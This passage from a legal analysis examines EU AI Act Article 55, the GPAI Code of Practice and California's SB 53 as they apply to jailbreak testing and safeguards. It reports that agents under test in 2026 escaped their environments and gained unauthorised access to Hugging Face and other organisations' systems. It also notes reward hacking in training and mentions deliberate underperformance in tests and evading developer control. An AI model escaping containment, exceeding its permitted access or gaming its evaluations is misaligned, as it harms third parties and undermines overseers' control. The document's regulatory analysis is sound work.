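Paragraph 2 gives developers three ways to demonstrate compliance. They can rely on an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Once a standard exists, following it creates a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that it has complied by other adequate means. Signing the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, so it doesn't shift the burden of proof in the same way as following a standard.

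For the most part, only the developer and the regulator see the test results. Paragraph 3 applies the Act's confidentiality rules to documents obtained under the article, including trade secrets. Someone injured after a jailbreak can't read the test records merely because the AI Office has them.

### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish a breach until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

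The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model through its API or source code. Its own testers could therefore try to jailbreak a model instead of relying on the developer's account. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that build on a model can also start the process by complaining about its developer, and the scientific panel can do so by sending the AI Office an alert.

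If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, or order the developer to withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the power to evaluate as covering unreleased models. Lawyers now dispute a closely related point.

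The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for a breach of Article 15. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the developer's response to the preliminary findings and find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a developer that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

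The negligence condition matters more here than it would under a law with a numerical standard. Article 55 doesn't define how much testing or mitigation is enough, so an investigation of a jailbroken model would probably focus on what the developer knew, how quickly it reacted, and what competent developers were doing at the time.

Shortly before these powers took effect, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), Uuk noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October.

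### The first test: agents that left their test environments

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the computer systems of three other organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

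None of the published accounts involves an outsider jailbreaking these models, so the incidents provide little evidence of how well the models resist manipulation. They matter here because the Commission's response will help determine when every duty in Article 55, including adversarial testing, begins to bind.

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. It acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

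If Article 55 applied, these admissions would weaken the developer's case under duty (b), which requires it to assess both a risk and its sources. A training process that rewards the wrong behaviour is such a source, and a warning that staff see and set aside is typical evidence of negligence. The developer could fairly argue that some of the warnings look important only in hindsight, because monitoring tools produce many harmless alerts. That defence is weaker for the observation in May, when the team had already noticed that models were getting out.

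Duty (d) fits the incidents less well because it covers protecting the model and its infrastructure from intruders, while a secure test environment is meant to keep the model from harming others. The two kinds of protection overlapped here, because the agents also gained access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

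In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the security questions covered whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

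On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open before the end of the month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a 6 December account of the Bloomberg story. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

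### Do the duties bind before release?

The argument against the Commission starts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A model goes on the market when it is first supplied commercially in the EU. Zhang Ying argues in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026) that together these definitions make the duties depend on release, so an unreleased model can cause systemic harm without any of the duties applying to it. Zhang treats this as a structural gap in a law designed around finished models.

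Article 2(8) supports the same reading, because it excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. In the remarks that Bot Mutiny reproduces, he also said that the Act's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and that treating an escape as putting the agent into service would be a stretch.

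An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should regulate such tests, but it doesn't show that the AI Act does. A virus harms people whether or not anyone sells it, whereas the Act is largely a product law, and the definitions that determine its scope refer to supplying a product. Impact on the EU market appears in the definition of systemic risk, which describes what a developer must assess once the duties apply. The official's test would also make the Act's coverage depend on luck, because the same careless experiment would fall outside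 it if the agent happened to enter a company with no European customers.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. A developer that loses control of an experiment isn't running such a trial, even if its agent is loose on the internet.

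The Commission has better arguments in Article 55 itself. Duty (b) expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and a duty to consider those risks would achieve little if it began only after development ended. Recital 114 also says that developers should evaluate models "in particular" before first placing them on the market, and the two-week notification rule can apply while training is still under way.

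A defender of the narrow reading can answer that these are conditions of release. A developer must test a model before selling it, much as a car maker must test a car's brakes, and breaks no rule if it never sells the model. This answer accounts well for the recital but is less convincing for duty (b), since a developer can't mitigate a risk after it has caused harm.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release to the public. She starts from the Hugging Face breach, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's report. She considers whether the Act covers such models an especially important question as AI companies increasingly use their own models for AI research and development.

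Recital 97 gives that view some support. It exempts a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses bring a model within the Act. These might include helping to run a commercial service or to build the next product. But a recital can't override an article, and Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act without setting these conditions.

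The model's history may matter more. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run and includes later versions that the developer makes from it. If OpenAI had built its research model from one it already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the research model was on the market all along. The guidelines don't bind the EU courts, and a court might hesitate to treat a heavily retrained research model as the same product.

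On the present text, Scannell's side has the stronger case where a separate model stays in the laboratory permanently, but the Commission's case is considerably better where a model is on its way to the market. Even if the duties begin only at release, a developer that releases the model must have dealt with the risks of its development, and ignoring warnings from the test phase would be evidence that it had not. Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg described a broadly similar theory, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

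For adversarial testing, the dispute mainly affects when the AI Office can act. If the duties begin at release, a developer can postpone red-teaming until the week before, and the AI Office can object only once the model is on the market. If they begin earlier, the AI Office can ask for test results while the developer can still change the model easily.

### Did the companies have to report the incidents?

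*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted a requirement to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. The Commission has since published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report doesn't amount to an admission of wrongdoing. Developers might otherwise not report incidents for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

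OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised forum. The other involved RubyGems, an online software registry, and became public through independent security researchers, who said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report rather narrowly.

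Article 55 leaves room for that. It doesn't specify how serious an incident must be, and the definition in Article 3(49) depends on results. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

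The Hugging Face breach could plausibly qualify through damage to the company's systems, or through a data protection breach if the agents reached personal data. Using a public website in a way its owner never intended probably would not qualify unless it led to something worse. The definition also excludes cases where an agent leaves its test environment but staff stop it before it does any damage, although a regulator would learn a lot from such a near miss.

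*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), also on Lawfare, concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The research exemption is a further obstacle to reporting. Constantin points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. If so, whether the AI Office hears about such a breach could depend on which of a company's models took part. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle whether the rules required it, since a company may report out of caution without accepting that it had to.

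A narrow reporting duty also makes the other duties harder to enforce. The scientific panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, too few to watch every developer's experiments, and the office relied on outside researchers to reveal the RubyGems incident.

### The jailbreak example under Article 55

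The research exemption no longer matters in the jailbreak example, because the developer had released the model months before the harm. Article 55 applies if the model took more than 10^25 operations to train or the Commission has designated it.

The harm must also relate to a systemic risk, as it clearly does if the user obtained help with a biological weapon. Article 55 doesn't require developers to prevent every individual fraud, so if the user tricked one pensioner out of her savings, the Commission would need to show that the jailbreak made such fraud possible on a large scale.

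Article 55 sets no minimum testing time and doesn't itself require outside testers. The developer therefore has a good case that its three weeks of testing and two repairs met duty (a), provided it documented the work. The third jailbreak alone doesn't prove that the tests were inadequate.

Whether the developer's tests were adequate depends on how the third jailbreak relates to the first two. If it is the second one with a few words changed, a developer that reran only the original prompt would struggle to show that its methods reflected the state of the art, because testing a repair against close variants is basic practice. If the third jailbreak used a technique that no researcher had described before, the Commission would have little to criticise in the tests.

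Duty (b) continues after release because it covers risks from the model's use. If the stranger published the jailbreak on a Monday and the user caused harm that afternoon, the developer had almost no time to act. But if the jailbreak circulated for six weeks, the developer could have blocked the technique, restricted the affected feature or suspended accounts that used it. Its careful testing before release would not excuse doing nothing during that time.

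The publication alone would probably not be a serious incident, since nobody has yet suffered harm. Once the user has caused a death or another result the Act lists, the developer must report it and possible corrective measures without undue delay, even if it believes its testing was faultless.

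## The EU Code of Practice: what the tests must consist of

Article 55 requires developers to attack their most capable models, but doesn't specify how long they should spend on it, who should do it or how skilled the attackers should be. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which came out on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and other interested groups. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers testing. The chapter has ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures", and an appendix on how to evaluate models.

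### Who signed, and what signing achieves

Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories that follow the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes would give them. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

Despite that endorsement, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to one of the chapter's stated objectives. The Commission could take action against a signatory that had followed every measure, although it would have to explain why a code it had called adequate was not enough. A signatory that departs from the Code doesn't automatically break the Act, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complied and has to find another.

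The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. The number of signatories overstates the reach of the Safety and Security chapter, which matters only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that has not signed the Code can show compliance by "other means", but these will probably have to resemble the Code. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of whatever a non-signatory does instead. Mätzler similarly interprets the AI Office's first requests for information as showing that the office expects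 developers either to have signed or to comply with the Code's three chapters by another route. A non-signatory can therefore choose different tests, but it should expect to explain why they are at least as good as the Code's.

### One model, from scenario to release

A signatory first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. The Code requires it to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The signatory must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or fundamental rights.

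For each risk, the developer writes scenarios under Measure 2.2. One might describe a biology graduate with no laboratory experience who uses the model for several weeks to plan the production of a pathogen. The choice of scenario determines whom the testers later have to imitate.

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". It lists red-teaming only as one example of a method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. It does require open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Signatories must still do adversarial testing, because Article 55 requires it and another part of the Code requires tests of safeguards under attack.

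The developer uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may express the estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

Under Measure 4.1, the developer compares its risk estimate with its own acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of the model's capabilities and for safeguards that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

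The Code requires a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" and leaves its size to the developer. For example, if tests suggest that the safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts, about 10 of 1,000 people who each try once would succeed. A developer that assumed a 95% rate instead, to allow for a new jailbreak technique, would have to decide whether about 50 successes would still be acceptable.

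Measure 4.2 allows the developer to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it. This is relevant to the dispute over the agents that escaped during testing, because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, which includes risk assessment during development. A voluntary code can't extend the scope of the Act, but a signatory would find it awkward to argue that its risk management could wait until release.

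Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report under Commitment 7. The report must justify the decision to proceed and identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, give the relevant test results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling is useful because a developer could otherwise pick examples in which the model behaved well.

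The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The full version can follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report with the main justification without delay. The AI Office may therefore see the detailed test results only after the public has started using the model.

### How skilled the testers must be

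A dangerous model can look harmless if testers write poor prompts, give it no tools or accept its first refusal. Model elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, and Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to do this at least as skilfully as the misusers in their scenarios. If a scenario involves an organised group with programmers, testers who only type questions into a chat window do not meet that requirement. Testers must also reproduce the tools and software that customers are likely to connect to the model, and use techniques that make the model less likely to underperform deliberately in tests.

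This rule gives a developer a reason to assume unskilled attackers, since they make the test easier. The Code limits this by requiring "appropriate" scenarios and by making the developer describe its risk modelling to the AI Office. But even a realistic scenario describes one attacker at a time. Ten testers working for 20 days put in 200 person-days, while 2,000 users who each spend half a day trying to break the released model put in 1,000. Testers who are as skilled as each attacker can still fall short of the attackers' combined effort, and a careful developer would use its safety margin to cover the difference.

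Under Appendix 3.4, test teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The Code's suggested qualifications are a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work. Teams should also have adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. That version lets them measure what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards.

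The Model Report must compare the risk with and without safeguards. If a model completes 80% of a set of dangerous tasks without safeguards and 5% with them, the case for releasing it depends almost entirely on the safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the developer must test it, including by jailbreaking.

The Code's appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and evaluation methods, not as a fixed minimum. The period covers designing, debugging and analysing the evaluation as well as running it, so the time left for attacking the model may be much shorter.

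### Outside testers before and after release

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that qualifies as safe. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The second applies if the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then count the missing outside tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

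Outside evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This independence could be difficult to achieve in a small field where developers are the main customers. The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, records questions about how to score financial and management independence and describes the office's views as subject to change.

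Measure 3.5 covers researchers who study a model after release. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It must also publish its criteria for selecting them, and it promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings.

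The promise in Measure 3.5 applies only if evaluators do not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. On its most natural reading, the promise protects only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so it would not cover someone who finds a jailbreak independently and publishes it.

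### Why "state of the art" keeps rising

Article 8 of the AI Act measures high-risk systems against techniques that the field has accepted. The Code calls such techniques "best practice" and defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A testing method that only one laboratory uses might therefore already count as state of the art.

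The standard rises as methods spread. Suppose one developer builds an automated attacker that finds jailbreaks human testers miss. While few others use it, it belongs to the forefront. Once every developer uses it, it becomes best practice, and a signatory needs something better to stay ahead. The sensible reading of the definition is that a signatory must use the best method it can reasonably get, whether or not its competitors do, because a literal reading would be impossible to satisfy if everyone already used the best known method.

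Samwald and colleagues had good reason to aim for a standard above best practice. If accepted practice were the standard, developers would comply even if they all tested badly. But under the higher standard, a developer can't be sure which new methods count until the AI Office or a court decides. The Code reduces this problem by accepting a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and by allowing alternative means that achieve equal or better safety.

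New evaluation methods can also affect models already on sale. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its justification for release no longer holds, and the Code gives a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example of such a reason. A developer that tested its model only against fixed attack templates might have to reconsider its justification once adaptive attacks become available.

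According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside testing so far has been done through external interfaces before release. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators instead get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as employees do. The evaluation organisation METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. In November, the AI Office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to invite experts to a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in such evaluations. It has not decided that signatories must use embedded evaluators. If it did, some outside tests that look adequate today would no longer be enough.

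### What "sufficiently robust" leaves to the developer

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. The requirement comes closer to a duty to achieve a result than anything in Article 55.

The measure sets no maximum success rate and no minimum number of hours that a safeguard must hold out. It has to be read with the commitment it belongs to, which requires safeguards to keep systemic risks acceptable. The developer writes the criteria for what is acceptable, the scenarios, and the safety margin. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore follow their own criteria faithfully and reach different conclusions about the same safeguard.

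The Code is more specific about theft. For outside attackers who want to steal a model's weights and don't work for a state, it describes a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and the infrastructure for a major cyberattack. It has no comparable description of someone attempting a jailbreak. It could have required safeguards to withstand a skilled tester for 100 hours, for example, since the UK's AI Security Institute already measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to break them. A fixed number would soon be outdated and would depend on the tester's skill, but the drafters accepted the same weakness in their description of the thief.

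This may be partly because the science is unsettled. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found "no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards are effective". It proposes that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how the model performs once they have. Developers would report both separately for each way of offering the model, because vetted researchers may get a version with fewer restrictions than the public does.

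The word "sufficiently" still imposes some requirement. The Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the commitment on who manages risk within a company, uses a similar method, considering the wording, surrounding text and purpose, and then principles such as proportionality. Applied to Measure 5.1, that method would rule out criteria so lenient that no jailbreak could make the risk unacceptable, and would set a stricter standard for a model that can help build a weapon than for one that can't.

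Open models are the hardest case. The measure tells developers to take their release strategy into account, so refusals that a user can easily train away should count for little when judging whether such a model is acceptable. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough without them, perhaps because dangerous material was filtered out of the training data, or hold back the weights. Many open models do not refuse reliably even before anyone retrains them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models from ten major developers and found that the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious model overall refused almost all of them. Some of the models were old or small, so the result reflects the market better than it reflects signatories' current releases.

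The chapter's structure also bears on whether "cybersecurity" in Article 55 includes resistance to jailbreaks, as Nolte and colleagues argue it does. Samwald and colleagues put jailbreaks under safety mitigations and limited the separate cybersecurity commitment to unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. They cite Recital 115, which mentions circumvention of safety measures, for the cybersecurity commitment but not for the safety mitigations commitment. This suggests that they took the narrower view of cybersecurity. The Code doesn't bind a court on the meaning of the Act, and the classification makes little difference to signatories, because the Code covers jailbreaks either way.

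### What outsiders can learn about signatories' tests

The public sees little of this testing. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. Companies can volunteer more, but their own accounts are no substitute for the test records. Shortly before enforcement began, for example, OpenAI described how its practices line up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

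Even the AI Office may struggle to compare the reports it receives. GovAI found in its October 2026 study of biological risk that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that they give less consistent attention to special access programmes than to ordinary releases. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results.

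Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that missing data is only part of the gap. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she writes that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That is largely right about disclosure to the public, but too strong about disclosure to the AI Office, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and to produce them on request. Stopping a round of testing would often be such a decision. But the AI Office has to know to ask, and her proposed public taxonomy of these choices would help it do so.

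In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted under the Code's four compulsory risks. They gave each model every item in four altered forms, changing such things as the wording or framing, and once more inside a simulated workplace with documents and pressure to finish a task. The models scored 14 to 37 points lower on their worst result for each item than on their average result.

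Some of that drop comes from taking the worst of five results. A model that fails each version of an item 10% of the time, at random, has an average score of 90. It passes all five versions only 59% of the time (0.9^5), so its worst-case score is 59, which is 31 points lower even though no wording is harder for it than another. Also, in a blind check, only 83% of the sampled alterations preserved the original harm. The worst case is still the more relevant figure for misuse, because an attacker can try five times too. A developer that based its acceptance decision on average scores would need a large safety margin.

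The same study gives little evidence that signing predicts how a company's models behave. Emmerson and colleagues show overall scores for nine developers, with higher scores meaning safer models. Anthropic scored highest at 73.5 and Mistral AI lowest at 17.9, and both have signed. Z.ai, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek have not signed, and their scores fell in between. The scores don't measure legal compliance, and the chapter may not cover every model in the sample.

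FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of four leading models are a closer comparison, because all four developers have signed the chapter. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models from Google and xAI failed. The test was fairly easy to pass because it used only fixed attacks. The paper adds that developers could prevent the failures with publicly described defences that others already use.

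That last finding matters most under the Code. Defences that several developers already use are close to the Code's definition of best practice, so a signatory without them would need a good reason, such as evidence that its model isn't capable enough for the risk to depend on safeguards. The results don't establish a breach, because outsiders can't tell whether the companies had such a reason without seeing their Model Reports. They do show that four companies can accept the same "sufficiently robust" standard and release models that differ enormously in how hard they are to jailbreak.

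### The jailbreak example under the Code

If the developer in the jailbreak example has signed the Code, its own records should largely decide whether it complied.

The first question is whether any of the developer's scenarios described someone like the eventual user. If one did, the developer can show that it tested against the right kind of attacker. If none did, the AI Office would ask whether it was reasonable at the time to leave such a user out.

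Three weeks of testing is 15 business days, five fewer than the Code's example. If the developer spent two more weeks designing the tests and analysing the results, the total would be 25, which it could easily defend. If it did all of this within the three weeks, it would have to explain why this risk needed less time than most. The test logs should record what access the outside testers had and whether anyone attacked the two repairs with new variants.

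Finding two jailbreaks in 15 days should have worried the developer. If testers find jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of two per 15 days, and the repairs had not lowered that rate, another 15 days of the same testing would have found none only about 14% of the time (e^−2). A clean second round would therefore have been fairly good evidence of improvement. If there was no second round, the developer released the model with good reason to expect a third jailbreak, which makes its record of the safety margin critical. The Code allows such a release, provided the developer had judged the risk acceptable even with some successful attacks and had written down why.

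The Model Report should list the conditions that would undermine the decision to release the model. If a public universal jailbreak is among them, the developer must reassess the model and update the report within a reasonable time after one appears. Monitoring records would show when staff first saw the jailbreak and what they did about it. The Code suggests monitoring public forums and social media, so a developer that didn't do so would find it hard to claim it was unaware of the jailbreak.

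For reporting harm, the Code replaces Article 55's "without undue delay" with deadlines. Once the developer learns that its model was involved, it has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health. It must later add an analysis of the cause, including any safeguard that the user circumvented. If that analysis traces the third jailbreak to a weakness that the outside testers had already described in writing, the developer will find it very hard to argue that its safeguards were sufficiently robust.

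## California's SB 53: publishing a safety framework and keeping to it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine those that don't comply. The EU Code of Practice specifies how skilled testers must be and suggests how long an evaluation might take, but SB 53 leaves such choices to the developer. California's legislature had earlier passed a much more demanding bill.

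### The vetoed bill, SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from their largest models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). The Hill reported that developers would have had to test these models before release. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have sent their safety plans to the state Attorney General, who could have held the developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

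SB 1047 used the negligence standard of reasonable care, so a court could have found a developer's tests inadequate even if the developer had done everything it planned. Under SB 53, a court mostly compares what the developer did with what it published.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

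Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around their recommendations in July 2025. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the experts' approach as "trust, but verify". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers had weakened it by dropping safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

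Newsom's objection about size applies almost as well to SB 53, which he signed, because it also selects models by the computation used to train them. A crude threshold does less harm there, though, because the law mainly requires disclosure. The legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions.

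### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the first training run and 2 × 10^25 to refine the model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. A startup that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the developer itself used or intends to use.

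Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so the Act sets no fine for smaller ones that break these rules.

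A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
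- evade the control of its developer or user

This leaves out some of what jailbreakers do. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs a cyberattack step by step, a human is overseeing the conduct, so the second item doesn't seem to apply. The EU Code has no such limit in its category of large-scale cyberattacks. The "single incident" requirement also makes it hard to count thousands of small, separate frauds as one catastrophe.

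The Act excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose model. A developer could therefore defend itself by showing that a jailbroken model only repeated a published textbook, but not by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

### What a large developer must publish

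The safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework", must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Four bear directly on adversarial testing. The developer must describe how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on those assessments. It must also describe how it reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards.

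The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. It must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

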